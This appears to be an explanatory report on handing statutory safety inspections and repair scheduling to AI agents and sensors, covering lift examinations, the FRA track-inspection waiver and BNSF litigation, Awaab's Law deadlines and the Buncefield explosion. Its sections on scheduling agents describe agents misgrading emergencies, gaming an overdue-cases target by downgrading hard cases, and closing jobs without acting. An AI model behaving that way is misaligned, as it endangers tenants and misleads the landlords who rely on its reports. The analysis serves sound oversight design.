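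The next thorough examination is due in April. The agent has found no other faults, so the company cancels the visit. Unless an examination scheme allows a longer interval, the company breaches regulation 9 of LOLER once the six months are up, even if the lift is in perfect condition. A clean report from the agent does not prevent the breach, even if it is signed by one of the contractor's engineers who has not examined the lift.

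If the company keeps the appointment instead, it will typically have appointed an inspection body, according to LEIA's *SAFed Guidelines on the supplementary tests of in-service lifts* (2021). The body's examiner inspects the lift and decides whether it needs further tests. *Raising the ante on safety*, an article from the Society of Operations Engineers, lists the industry's tests for door interlocks, overspeed devices, brakes, suspension and counterweights, among other parts. The agent's data may affect the examiner's decision. For example, if the data shows that the car has started stopping a few millimetres lower each week, the examiner has a good reason to ask for a brake test.

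The examiner finds a worn suspension rope that could become dangerous by the end of June. The report must state the repair needed and that date, and the company must not use the lift past that date without the repair. The agent can order the new rope and, if it has the necessary controls, take the lift out of service on time. It can also store the report, which the company must keep until the next report or for two years, whichever is later.

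Monitoring can also lead to an extra examination. If the lift car overspeeds and the emergency brake stops it, the company probably has to arrange another thorough examination, because LOLER requires one after exceptional circumstances that could jeopardise the lift's safety. The company would be in breach if an agent reset the lift and let people use it before that examination.

It is less clear whether LOLER applies to the lift in the six-storey block of flats. HSE's *Passenger lifts and escalators* says that LOLER may not apply to a lift that people at work do not use. But if the caretaker rides in the lift to clean each floor, an employee is using it at work, and the landlord would be wise to assume that LOLER applies. Even if no one uses the lift at work, section 3 of the 1974 Act protects the residents, and HSE considers that a similar examination regime may be reasonably practicable.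 The landlord would then be freer to argue for a different interval based on sensor data, but would have to prove that the arrangement was good enough. Its insurer might insist on six-monthly examinations anyway.

In the office, the examiner signs the April report, or a named person authenticates it on the examiner's behalf. The contractor signs for its own maintenance work, including the adjustment to the third-floor doors.

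## When a regulator lets automated inspection replace human visits

In September 2026 HSE left the lifting and pressure rules unchanged, partly because it lacked evidence for changing them. The US railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025), has gone further. In December 2025 it allowed railways to halve their routine visual track inspections if they also run measuring equipment over the track every month. The equipment measures the track but does not order repairs or close jobs, so it is not an AI agent. But the FRA had to decide how much of a person's visit a machine could replace, and what should happen if the results got worse. Anyone who replaces a caretaker's rounds with an agent faces the same decisions.

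### What inspectors and sensors can find

Federal rules dating from 1971 require a qualified inspector to examine most main track twice a week. The central requirement, which Judge Smith (2023) quotes in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, is that the inspector go on foot or in a vehicle slow enough to allow a proper look at the track. Slower lines with light freight traffic and no passenger trains need only one visit a week. Railways may add automated inspections without the FRA's permission, but they need it to drop human ones.

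The automated system measures the track's geometry with lasers and other sensors mounted on a locomotive or on a car that an ordinary train can pull. Track geometry includes the distance between the rails (gauge), how level and straight each rail is, and the difference in height between the two. The FRA sorts track into classes, and the higher classes allow higher speeds but require tighter tolerances. A geometry fault counts as a defect if trains would have to slow to the speed limit of a lower class for the track to comply. If that class is two or more levels lower, the FRA calls the fault a "multiclass drop" defect, which is the severe kind.

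In 2023 the FRA listed several track conditions that geometry sensors cannot directly detect, including poor drainage, vegetation, decaying crossties (sleepers in British usage), defects in the bars that join rails, and problems with switches and crossings. The track inspectors' union adds cracked rails to the list. It also argues that an inspector who sees the same line twice a week notices small changes and can spot several minor faults that might together derail a train.

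The railways reply that the sensors pick up the symptoms. In an Associated Press interview that appears in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, said that if components such as crossties stop doing their job, the track geometry will change. This is a good answer for faults that develop gradually, but it is weaker for a cracked joint bar that holds the rails in line until it snaps, or a blocked drain that does no damage until a storm.

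The two sides also quote very different figures. BNSF, one of the largest American freight railways, reported that manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while the automated system found 4.54. The union says the sensors can detect only 26% of track defects, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Both could be right, because BNSF was defending the system's record on geometry defects, such as gauge faults, and the union was counting defects of every kind, including those the system could miss, such as rotten crossties.

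### The test programmes and BNSF's waiver

In 2018 the FRA approved programmes at each of the largest freight railways to test different combinations of sensor runs and reduced visual inspections. BNSF's programme covered 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming. According to Smith, the FRA found that the automated system there identified 200 defects for every one identified visually.

Several railways in the programmes, however, never reduced their visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results could show what the sensors added but not what would be lost if inspectors came less often. The FRA concluded only that the programmes had demonstrated "potential safety benefits" from the sensors. Similarly, a landlord who tries out an agent while the caretaker keeps doing full rounds can't tell what would be lost with fewer rounds, unless someone records which faults the caretaker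 found and the agent missed.

BNSF applied in July 2020 to introduce the system across its network. In January 2021 the FRA granted a five-year waiver for the original territory and a 4,635-mile route between Chicago and Los Angeles. The FRA thought wider use was premature because weather, geography and operations varied so much across the network, but it set conditions "which if met, will allow BNSF to expand" the arrangement.

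That June, BNSF asked to add 4,717 miles, mostly between Chicago and Seattle. The FRA refused in March 2022, saying an advisory committee was still working on a national recommendation and the agency did not want to cut that process short for individual railways. It also turned down requests from Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern to expand their programmes, according to FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*.

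### *BNSF v Federal Railroad Administration*

BNSF challenged the refusal in the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. In March 2023 three judges set it aside because the FRA had "barely articulated any basis at all". They gave the agency 100 days to reconsider, without deciding whether the wider waiver would be safe.

The FRA refused again in June 2023, this time for three reasons. It still wanted to wait for the advisory committee. It also said BNSF had not shown that an expanded waiver would improve railway safety, and that BNSF's use of the existing waiver did not justify a larger one. The committee's work ended in March 2024 without a consensus, which removed the first reason.

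The court issued its second decision, *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, in June 2024. Smith (2024), writing for the majority, held that the FRA had applied the wrong legal test. The statute allows a waiver that is "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety", but does not require the railway to prove that the waiver would improve safety. This error made the refusal "arbitrary and capricious", a standard ground on which American courts overturn agency decisions.

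The difference matters because BNSF could use the sensors without a waiver. The court therefore had to compare sensors plus all the required visual inspections with sensors plus fewer inspections. Two inspections a week will usually catch at least as much as one, so a railway could rarely prove that dropping one improves safety, unless its inspectors do something more useful with the time. The court did not explain what "consistent with" safety means, so it is unclear whether the FRA could accept a small loss of safety in return for some other public benefit.

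The majority added that the refusal would have failed even under the FRA's own test. The FRA had cited the sensors' inability to detect problems such as poor drainage and decaying crossties, but it had considered those limits in January 2021 and granted the waiver anyway. An agency may change its mind, but it has to explain why it no longer accepts its earlier findings, and the FRA had not done so. This part of the ruling doesn't establish that the sensors' blind spots are harmless.

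The majority also read the 2021 conditions as a promise that BNSF could expand if the first stage went well, and the majority thought it had. The majority ordered the FRA to expand the waiver instead of giving the agency a third chance to decide. The order bound only the FRA and BNSF, and only for the waiver's five years.

Judge James Graves dissented in part. He agreed that the refusal was unlawful, but only because the FRA had never explained how its wish for uniform national rules justified it. He thought the court should not have considered the FRA's other two reasons, because the agency had added them after its original decision. Only two judges therefore supported the ruling on the legal test, but it is still the court's holding.

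In his view, meeting the 2021 conditions entitled BNSF to apply again but not to receive approval. He would have sent the case back to the FRA, which had made no findings the court could review on matters such as the northern route's weather. He was persuaded that the FRA could not fully assess BNSF's record, because BNSF had not cut visual inspections as far as its waiver allowed. He also warned that the harm from fewer inspections could take years to appear. This is a serious objection to any short trial, but he acknowledged that the FRA could have raised such concerns when it first refused and did not.

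### The national waiver of December 2025

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked for a waiver that all its members could use. On 5 December the FRA granted a stricter version for five years and opened it to every railway, including commuter lines.

| | What the railways requested | What the FRA allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections (normally twice a week) | Twice a month | Once a week |
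| Sensor runs | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Deadline for dealing with severe defects | 48 hours | Immediately on notification |
| Deadline for dealing with other defects | 72 hours | 24 hours after notification |
| Poor results | Return to normal inspections after two months over the limits | Return to normal inspections from the next inspection week |

A railway that wants to use the waiver must give the FRA 30 days' notice and list the stretches of track it will cover. It cannot change the list for a year, which prevents it from dropping a stretch that starts to produce bad results. It must also train its inspectors and their supervisors in the new procedures before it starts. The monthly runs must cover main track and sidings, but not crossovers or the diverging routes at junctions.

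A reviewer whom the railway has trained and qualified must then check all the data. Every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer decides that it is an error, such as a sudden jump in gauge recorded at a frog, the part of a switch where two rails cross. Someone must then measure each confirmed defect on the ground. The FRA does not require anyone to visit the places where the reviewer dismissed a reading, so a mistaken dismissal could leave a real defect in the track until the next visual inspection or sensor run.

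The Federal Railroad Administration's letter requires railways to "protect" defects by the deadlines, though the Associated Press described these as time limits for repairs. Railways can protect a defect by slowing the trains. Tolerances are wider at lower speeds, so a speed restriction can bring a geometry defect within the rules until a crew repairs it.

Railways must also have no more than 2.0 defects, and no more than 0.1 severe defects, per 100 miles tested. If the sensors find 9 defects in 400 miles, the rate is 2.25 per 100 miles, so the relief stops. The railway has until Saturday to calculate the rate, and must return to the normal visual inspections in the inspection week that starts on Sunday. It must continue them until the rates are back within the limits.

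With 8 defects, the railway would have been exactly at the limit and could have continued. But a single severe defect in 400 miles is 0.25 per 100 miles, which is enough to stop the relief.

The size of the area also affects the result, and each railway proposes how to group its routes for this calculation. The inspectors' union, BMWED, says Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, while BNSF divided nearly 24,000 miles into two. One severe defect would put an average Union Pacific group over the limit, but an average BNSF group could have eleven and stay within it, even if they were all on the same stretch. The FRA tells railways to consider how similar the routes and traffic are when forming groups, but sets no maximum size.

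A railway could also improve its figures by imposing a blanket speed restriction just before a sensor run, so that fewer faults counted as defects, and lifting it afterwards without doing any work. In its letter, the FRA prohibits this as data manipulation. The FRA may also run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare the results.

### When the clock starts

The deadlines for dealing with a defect start when the railway is "notified" of it. The FRA defines this as the moment the qualified reviewer validates the data, so the time between the sensor run and the review does not count toward the deadlines.

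Suppose a sensor car records a severe gauge defect at nine on Monday morning and the reviewer doesn't open the file until Wednesday afternoon. Trains could cross the defect at full speed for more than two days without the railway missing the deadline. An ordinary defect in the same file could then wait until Thursday afternoon.

To prevent this, the FRA requires railways to review the data "promptly and without unreasonable delay that might pose a heightened safety risk". A two-day wait for a severe defect may well breach that condition. But the condition sets no limit in hours, so the FRA would have to argue afterwards about what was reasonable. The wait will depend largely on how many reviewers the railway employs and how much data each has to check. BNSF told the court that its system sends reports to inspectors in real time, so it would struggle to blame a delay on slow equipment.

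The FRA had a good reason to involve a reviewer, because slowing trains for every false reading would disrupt service. It could have kept the reviewer and set a maximum time for the review, or required a temporary speed restriction after any severe reading until someone had checked it. A landlord buying an agent that reads photographs of fire doors can avoid the same gap by writing into the contract that the time limit for a response runs from when the caretaker takes the photograph.

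### What happened in 2026

Union Pacific started using the waiver on 29 March 2026. BNSF had been operating under a temporary extension of its own waiver. It started using the new one on its southern territory on 5 April and planned to add its northern territory on 5 July. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that supports the technology, says CSX joined in July and Norfolk Southern in August. BMWED says it has confirmation that Union Pacific and BNSF reduced visual inspections to once a week where the waiver took effect that spring.

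Each railway must send the FRA a monthly report, which the FRA has committed to publish with its own analysis. According to BMWED's (2026) reading of the first month's data, human inspectors found far more defects than the sensors did, and the data come nowhere near the 200-to-1 ratio that the Association of American Railroads has relied on.

The union represents the inspectors whose visits the waiver reduces, so it has an interest in the outcome, as the railways do. Its comparison is also limited, because inspectors look for many kinds of fault and visit every week, while the sensors detect one kind and may pass only once a month. The totals therefore do not show which method is better at finding gauge faults, but they suggest that the earlier ratio is a poor guide to how much a railway loses by sending inspectors less often.

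BMWED's complaint about coverage is harder to answer. BMWED says that BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles that the sensors had not tested, and Union Pacific more than 100. The waiver reduces human visits on the assumption that the sensors run every month, so track that misses a run gets fewer visits without the automated test meant to replace them. Railways must report these gaps and describe anything they did to reduce the risk, but they do not automatically have to restore the second weekly visit.

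Norfolk Southern's track near Altoona, Pennsylvania, had four derailments in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect there on 2 August. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced its visual inspections there and was using the sensors only to supplement them. If so, fewer inspections cannot have caused those two derailments, but the company also cannot use its results from the area to argue for fewer inspections. Under the FRA's letter, a railway cannot use such evidence unless it has reduced its inspections.

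### The attempt to put two visits a week into statute

Dina Titus, a Democratic member of Congress from Nevada, proposed writing the twice-weekly visual inspection into federal statute. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would apply to main lines where trains may run at the speeds allowed on Class 3 track or above. A qualified inspector would have to visit these lines twice a week, with at least one day between visits. Railways would also have to run geometry sensors, but often only a few times a year, compared with every month under the waiver.

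The amendment would remove the delay between the detection of a defect and the start of the railway's duty to act. The railway would have to correct the defect, protect it or take the track out of service "immediately upon detection", whether a person or a machine found it.

It would also ban any waiver of a federal railway safety regulation if the alternative inspection method "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" that the FRA recognises as unsafe. Geometry sensors could not meet this standard because they cannot detect rotten crossties or blocked drains, and if BNSF's figures are roughly right, human inspectors could not meet it either. A fairer test would compare all the defects found under the old arrangement with all those found under the new one, including those found on the remaining human visits.

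The House transportation committee adopted the amendment by 35 votes to 31 in May 2026. Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026) reports that five Republicans supported it. The committee's senior Democrat, Rick Larsen, voted against it to honour an agreement with the Republican chairman. The committee then approved the whole transport bill by 62 votes to 2 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026).

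The full House had not debated or voted on the bill by 6 November (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). Davis, who writes for a campaign group that opposes the bill, thought a vote unlikely in the few working days left before the new Congress. The proposal may return, because Larsen is expected to chair the committee from January 2027 and wants to use the bill as a starting point. Until Congress passes something like it, the second weekly visit remains mandatory unless the FRA waives it.

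### When someone has to be there

Other American rules still require a person to be physically present. In response to an inquiry, OSHA (2025) said on 1 April that a qualified trainer could not evaluate a forklift driver over a live video stream.

The forklift regulation lets trainees drive only under the "direct supervision" of someone with the knowledge, training and experience to train drivers and judge their competence. OSHA interprets this to mean that the supervisor must be physically present where the practical training and evaluation happen, though the employer still has some freedom over the content of the training.

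OSHA based its answer on the rule's wording and did not consider how clear the video was or whether remote evaluators make more mistakes. An employer would therefore still need someone on site even if it could show that an AI agent watching six cameras judges drivers more accurately than any trainer. There is also a practical reason for the rule, which OSHA's letter does not give. A trainer on site can stop a trainee who is about to reverse into a colleague.

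The track inspection rule also required a person to be present, but Congress had given the FRA the power to waive it, and the FRA did so after years of trials. OSHA, by contrast, was only explaining what an existing rule meant. A duty-holder who wants to replace a legally required visit therefore has to find out whether anyone can grant an exemption and has done so. Good test results may persuade a regulator to grant one, but the visit is still required until it does.

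### Copying the design where no waiver is needed

Where the law sets a goal and leaves the method open, a duty-holder can use the FRA's conditions as a model. Suppose the company with the six-storey block installs a self-testing fire alarm and wants the caretaker to test it monthly instead of weekly. The weekly interval comes from a British Standard, not the Fire Safety Order, so the company needs no waiver, but it still has to show that its maintenance system is suitable.

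The company should first list which parts of the alarm the self-test covers. If the self-test does not measure how loud the sounders are inside the flats, the caretaker still has to check that. The FRA similarly waived only one of the two weekly visits and kept the other for everything the sensors cannot detect.

Next, the company needs a measure of performance and a limit set before the trial begins. The obvious measure is the number of faults that the self-test misses and the caretaker finds on the monthly round. A rate per 100 miles makes sense for a railway with thousands of miles of track, but a block with 40 sounders will have too few faults for a meaningful rate. A sensible limit would be a single missed sounder.

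Someone who understands the alarm should review every failed or unclear result within a set time after the test. If the agent can dismiss a result as a false reading without a person looking at it, the company has left out the reviewer the FRA's scheme depends on.

Finally, the weekly tests should resume automatically when the self-test misses a fault. Without a rule agreed in advance, a manager who has already counted the savings may be tempted to wait for another month's data. The FRA rejected the railways' request for a two-month grace period because it thought the delay did not adequately address the risk of derailment.

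Going back to the old system also requires people to run it. A railway that exceeds its limit on a Saturday may need twice as many visual inspections from the next day, which will be difficult if it has already cut its inspectors. FreightWaves reports that the FRA, under its previous leadership, proposed a rule to stop automated inspections from eliminating jobs. The 2025 waiver does not require a railway to keep enough inspectors to return to the normal schedule. Similarly, if the company with the six-storey block ends the caretaker's contract when the new alarm arrives, it will have nobody to press the call points when the self-test fails.

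## Letting an agent schedule inspections and repairs

An AI agent in England may schedule a landlord's safety checks, because the rules on who can carry out a check don't restrict who books it. But where the law sets a date, missing a visit can itself be a breach, as with the office lift. And when a tenant reports a danger, the agent's grading of the report can determine whether the landlord responds in hours or weeks.

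### Where the date comes from

An agent can calculate some deadlines, such as those for the yearly gas check and the five-yearly electrical inspection. The gas rules let the landlord have the check done up to two months early and keep the same anniversary, so an agent that books at ten months has about eight weeks to rearrange cancelled visits. The electrical rules have no such allowance, so an inspection done six months early brings the next one forward by six months.

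Other intervals, such as those for fire alarm tests and pressure system examinations, depend on judgement. An agent can book visits at an interval that a person has set. If it starts lengthening the interval because the last few visits found nothing, it is making that judgement itself.

Repair deadlines usually start with an event. An unsatisfactory electrical report starts the 28-day limit for repairs, and a tenant's message about mould can start a 24-hour period. An agent has to recognise the event in a PDF or text message and apply the right period, because it cannot find these dates in a calendar.

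### Ten thousand homes

A hypothetical housing association lets 10,000 homes, each with a gas boiler. It needs 10,000 gas checks a year and, if it spreads its five-yearly inspections evenly, 2,000 electrical ones. That makes 12,000 checks a year, or about 230 a week. If its agent gets 99.5% of them done on time, 60 a year are late.

Even if 99.5% of gas checks are on time, each late one is a separate breach, and an offence unless the landlord can show that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The association therefore needs an explanation for each home where a check was late.

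The reasons for missed inspections matter more than the number missed. The association may have a defence in every case if 60 tenants repeatedly refused entry and it can prove how hard it tried to get in, but it will struggle to defend any of the cases if the agent dropped a block of 60 flats from the diary.

### When the tenant does not open the door

The gas regulations do not specify how many attempts amount to all reasonable steps. The government's *Awaab's Law: Draft guidance for social landlords* (2025), written for a newer law on repairs, gives some examples. They include offering a range of time slots, trying at different times of day, switching from phone calls to letters when one method fails, and translating messages. A landlord should also leave a notice after a failed visit. Later guidance has replaced the draft, but the list is a sensible starting point for any check that needs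 access.

An agent can do most of this work more persistently than office staff can, but it can also wrongly treat the number of messages sent as a measure of effort. A court is unlikely to count twenty text messages to a disconnected number as twenty attempts, because they all repeat the same failed method.

The law firm behind Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Awaab's Law* advises landlords to record all communication attempts, appointments, missed visits and escalation steps. For an agent, the log should also show:

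- the text of each message, the method used and whether it was delivered
- the slots offered and any reply
- who attended, when they arrived and what notice they left
- anything known to make access difficult, such as night shifts or a language barrier, and what changed as a result

Only someone who went to the property can supply a "no access" entry. The agent should not write one just because a contractor failed to upload a certificate, since the contractor may never have gone.

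A good log can also count against the landlord. If a tenant has said they work nights and the agent has offered only Tuesday mornings, the log proves that the landlord ignored an obvious solution.

### The deadlines in Awaab's Law

Awaab Ishak was two when he died in December 2020 after prolonged exposure to mould in his family's social home. His parents had complained repeatedly. Awaab's Law took effect for social landlords in England on 27 October 2025, through *The Hazards in Social Housing (Prescribed Requirements) (England) Regulations 2025*. The regulations add the landlord's duties to the tenancy agreement, so a tenant can sue over a missed deadline and the court can order the landlord to do the work. According to Nearly Legal's *Awaab's Law a summary overview of phase 1* (2025), the landlord has a defence if it "used all reasonable endeavours" to avoid the breach.

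The Regulations set out two grades of hazard. An emergency hazard poses a risk that a reasonable landlord would deal with within 24 hours, and this grade has covered almost every kind of housing hazard from the start. A significant hazard is serious but less immediate, and this grade at first covered only damp and mould.

Since 30 November 2026, significant hazards have also included excess cold and heat, falls, structural collapse, fire and explosions, electrical hazards and poor hygiene, according to MHCLG's *Social tenants get stronger protections from unsafe homes* (2026). The test also changed, and under MHCLG's *Awaab's Law: Guidance to support triaging of hazards* (2026), a hazard is now significant if a reasonable landlord would make it safe within 15 working days. An agent still working from the 2025 rules would apply the old test and leave a faulty socket out of the scheme unless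 it was an emergency.

| Event | What the landlord must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord has reasonable grounds to believe there is an emergency hazard | Investigate and complete any safety work | 24 hours |
| The landlord becomes aware of a possible significant hazard | Complete an investigation | 10 working days |
| The tenant asks for a physical inspection during a standard investigation | Complete an investigation that includes one | 10 working days from the request |
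| An investigation ends | Give the tenant a written summary, unless the required work is already finished | 3 working days |
| An investigation identifies safety work for a significant hazard | Complete that work | 5 working days |
| An investigation identifies further work to stop a hazard recurring | Begin the work | 5 working days, or up to 12 weeks if an earlier start is not reasonably practicable |

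A landlord that cannot finish the safety work in time must offer the household suitable alternative accommodation at its own expense, so rescheduling a repair can trigger a legal duty. Suppose a contractor's system moves a repair from Friday to the following Wednesday, and the five working days end on Monday. The landlord has to offer the household somewhere else to stay from the end of Monday, and an agent that only updates the appointment will miss this. Persuading the tenant to waive the deadline would not help, because regulation 18 makes void any agreement that limits the landlord's obligations.

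A further phase of Awaab's Law will cover the remaining housing hazards except overcrowding, according to the government's collection page, *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector*. The company with the six-storey block lets privately, so the law does not yet apply to it. The government began consulting on extending the law to private lets in October 2026, in MHCLG's *Extending Awaab's Law to private rented tenancies and to licences* (2026).

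### Who may investigate, and from where

A "competent investigator" must complete the investigation. The Regulations define this as a person who, in the landlord's reasonable opinion, has "the skills and experience necessary" to tell whether a home has a significant or emergency hazard. The landlord has some freedom in this choice but must choose a person, which probably excludes software, as under the 1999 Regulations. The wording is also less favourable to software than the 1999 wording in one respect, because it requires experience and does not accept knowledge instead.

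The investigator does not have to visit the property. The draft guidance gives the example of a tenant who sends a video of a broken front-door bolt, in a house on a busy road where two young children live. The landlord decides from the video that this is an emergency and sends a contractor the same day. An agent could ask for the video, check that it shows the bolt and send it to an investigator within minutes. If the agent itself decides there is no hazard and closes the case, no competent investigator has completed an investigation, and the time limit keeps running.

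A tenant can insist on a physical inspection before a standard investigation ends. After a remote investigation, the tenant can usually still demand one if preventive work has not begun. *What social landlords need to know following publication of final guidance*, an article by the law firm Pannone Corporate, describes this right as a safeguard against landlords using remote assessments to avoid proper scrutiny. The Regulations require no special wording, so an agent should treat "can someone come and look at it?" as a request for a physical inspection.

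### An emergency graded as routine

At four o'clock on a Friday, a tenant of the housing association uses its chat service to report mould across the only bedroom and behind the bed. The tenant is pregnant and short of breath. MHCLG's triage guidance gives almost identical facts as an example of an emergency. The agent records "mould, bedroom", grades the case as standard and books a surveyor for nine working days later.

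The 24 hours start when the association is aware of the problem and has reasonable grounds to believe it is an emergency. The tenant's message provided those grounds, so the agent's lower grade does not delay the start. Arguing that no human had read the message would probably fail, because the association invited tenants to report problems that way. The draft guidance treats a landlord as aware once a tenant tells one of its maintenance officers, even if the housing team hears about it later.

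The association is in breach by four o'clock on Saturday, but the agent's dashboard shows the case as on time for the next nine working days because it uses the wrong deadline.

To use the defence, the association would have to show that it made all reasonable endeavours to avoid this. Evidence that it had tested the agent on similar messages and had someone reviewing the agent's grades would help. A tenant may also complain to the Housing Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about social landlords. The Ombudsman will ask whether a standard investigation was reasonable and "must see evidence of the landlord's decision making" (*Complaints involving Awaab's Law landlord expectations*), and a grade with no reasons attached is poor evidence of that.

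An agent can grade a hazard correctly and still miss the deadline when it books the visit. A landlord must normally give 24 hours' written notice before entering, which would use up the whole emergency period. Shelter's *Hazards in social housing* points out that the tenant can agree to shorter notice. The agent therefore has to ask for that agreement straight away instead of sending its standard letter.

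### Why accuracy is a poor measure of triage

Serious hazards seem to be rare among the reports landlords receive. Inside Housing's *Awaab's Law* reports that Plus Dane Housing had 570 open cases in November 2026 and had identified 12 significant hazards since April. These figures cover different periods, so they do not give a rate. But if 12 reports in 570 were serious, an agent that graded every report as routine would be right 98% of the time and miss every serious hazard. The association should measure how many serious cases its agent catches.

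An agent can also cause harm by grading too many cases as emergencies. The research firm Verian held focus groups with 35 social landlords for MHCLG's *Awaab's Law: Test & Learn Research Report* (2026). Landlords described over-grading cases in this way to reduce the risk of missing a deadline, even though they were short of surveyors. An equally cautious agent could send the only surveyor on duty to a patch of mould above a shower while a child with asthma waits for an inspection.

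The landlords also said their records of tenants' vulnerabilities were often incomplete, but the Regulations judge a hazard by what the landlord knows, or reasonably ought to know, about the occupier. If the association's housing file mentions a tenant's lung disease but the triage agent cannot open that file, the association still knows about the disease. The agent should also ask tenants about vulnerabilities, since the guidance tells landlords to take most reports of them at face value.

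### How scheduling agents fail

An incomplete list of homes is the hardest failure to see, because the missing homes never show up as overdue. Suppose the association buys 200 homes from another landlord and they never get onto the agent's list. In an average year, the agent misses all 240 checks due on those homes and is late for about 59 of the other 11,760. That means 97.5% of all checks are on time, but the agent reports 99.5%. The association can find the missing homes by comparing the agent's list with one kept for another purpose, such as the rent accounts.

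Wrong starting dates leave more evidence, because the records will show two different dates. If an engineer checks a boiler on 3 March and the certificate arrives on 24 March, an agent that counts from the second date will book the next check up to three weeks late. Tenancy dates can matter too, because *The Electrical Safety Standards in the Private Rented Sector (England) (Amendment)* (2025) applied the electrical rules to older social tenancies later than to new ones. An agent with the wrong tenancy date could have set the wrong deadline for the first inspection.

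An agent may also close a job because a certificate has arrived, without acting on the result. An electrical report can be complete and properly signed but still be unsatisfactory. The inspection was on time, but the 28 days allowed for repairs have started and nobody has ordered any. A simple weekly search of the records for closed inspections with an unsatisfactory result and no repair job would find these cases.

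Targets can distort the grades. If the association instructs its agent to keep overdue emergencies below 2%, the agent can meet the target by moving difficult cases into a slower category, even if nobody intended that. The signs are downgrades shortly before a deadline, or fewer cases graded as emergencies on days when few contractors are free. MHCLG tells landlords in its guidance to leave their own budget and staff availability out of the grading, so an agent can use contractors' diaries to decide whom to send, but not to set priorities.

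Errors can also pass from one agent to another. One agent may talk to the tenant, another may book the visit, and the contractor's agent may assign the worker. If the first agent reduces the pregnant tenant's message to "mould, bedroom, standard", the other two can work correctly and still send someone far too late. Because each record matches the one before it, the mistake only shows up when someone compares the booking with the tenant's original message.

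*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) reports similar problems in teams of agents working on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and identifies 14 types of failure. In some cases an agent did not pass on information that another needed, or disregarded what another had supplied. In others the team finished without properly checking its result. Models have improved greatly since then, so the paper is a better guide to what to test for than to how often current products fail. The association can reduce the risk by attaching the tenant's original message to the job at every stage and preventing any later agent from changing the deadline.

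### Which decisions to hand over

The legal effect of a mistake is a good basis for deciding how much freedom to give the agent.

The agent can act alone when a mistake would leave the deadline unchanged or make the landlord act sooner than necessary. It can offer appointments, send reminders, book a gas check at ten months, arrange a physical inspection the tenant has asked for and raise a case to a higher grade. A mistake in these tasks usually results in a wasted visit. The association should still monitor how many cases the agent upgrades, because enough false emergencies will delay the real ones.

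The agent may propose decisions that would extend, end or remove a duty, but someone with the right knowledge should approve each one. These decisions include taking a home off the list, lengthening an interval, closing a job on a certificate, grading a report as routine or outside Awaab's Law, and ending attempts to gain access. An error in any of them can cause a breach and hide it, because the job disappears from the overdue list.

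Approval has to come quickly enough to catch an emergency that the agent has graded as routine. If the agent proposes a routine grade on Friday afternoon and nobody reviews it until Monday, the deadline for a real emergency will already have passed. The agent should keep the shorter deadline on the case until someone confirms the lower grade.

The agent must pass some cases to a person at once because harm or a breach could occur before the next routine review. These include any sign of an emergency hazard, an electrical report showing an existing danger, a refusal of access during an emergency, and a repair that will miss its safety deadline. The person on call needs the authority to send a contractor or pay for a hotel that night. If a tenant reports smelling gas, the agent should immediately give them the gas emergency number, before it alerts anyone at the association.

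## How courts have treated reliance on automated systems

By December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on an AI agent that carried out a statutory safety duty. *BNSF v Federal Railroad Administration* was close to the subject, but the judges were reviewing a regulator's reasons, and no one was accused of a breach. Anyone advising the company with the six-storey block therefore has to reason from cases about a fuel gauge, two cars, an airline's chatbot, a tax office's letter and lawyers who cited non-existent cases. The fuel gauge case is the closest, because it involved an automated safety function and led to convictions under the 1974 Act. Each of the others is relevant to one step of the argument.

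### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire began filling with petrol from a pipeline. Soon after three in the morning, the gauge that measured the petrol level stuck, so the control room screen showed the same level for the rest of the night while the petrol kept rising. None of the tank's three high-level alarms sounded, because they all took their readings from the stuck gauge.

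A separate switch should then have closed the valves. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the maintenance contractor had left the padlock off because its staff thought it was only meant to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill from the roof at about half past five, and at 6.01 the vapour exploded. The blast injured more than 40 people and started a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate would have been full of people on a weekday.

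HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major hazard sites as the Competent Authority, explained the causes in *Buncefield*. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and did not always log the fault. They had a habit of "working to alarms", which meant waiting for an alarm to signal that a tank was nearly full.

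Five companies were sentenced in July 2010. The fines for the first three include penalties for polluting water.

| Company | Role | Safety offence | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the site day to day | Pleaded guilty under sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act | £3.6 million |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage (HOSL) | Legal operator of the site, owned by Total and Chevron | Convicted after a trial under the major accident regulations | £1.45 million |
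| British Pipeline Agency | Ran neighbouring tanks | Pleaded guilty under the major accident regulations | £300,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems 2003 | Installed the switch and maintained the gauge | Convicted after a trial under section 3 | £1,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | Convicted after a trial under section 3 | £1,000 |

The figure for Total comes from the BBC's *Firms ordered to pay almost £10m over Buncefield blast* and SHP's *£5.3m fine for Buncefield devastation*, but the fines the regulators list for Total add up to only £2.6 million. Motherwell had gone into liquidation before sentencing, so its fine is a poor guide to what a solvent supplier could expect.

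HOSL had no employees, and its board met twice a year. The Competent Authority accepted that HOSL could choose how to carry out its functions but said it "could not delegate its obligations as operator". A landlord that leaves everything to a managing agent and its software is in a similar position.

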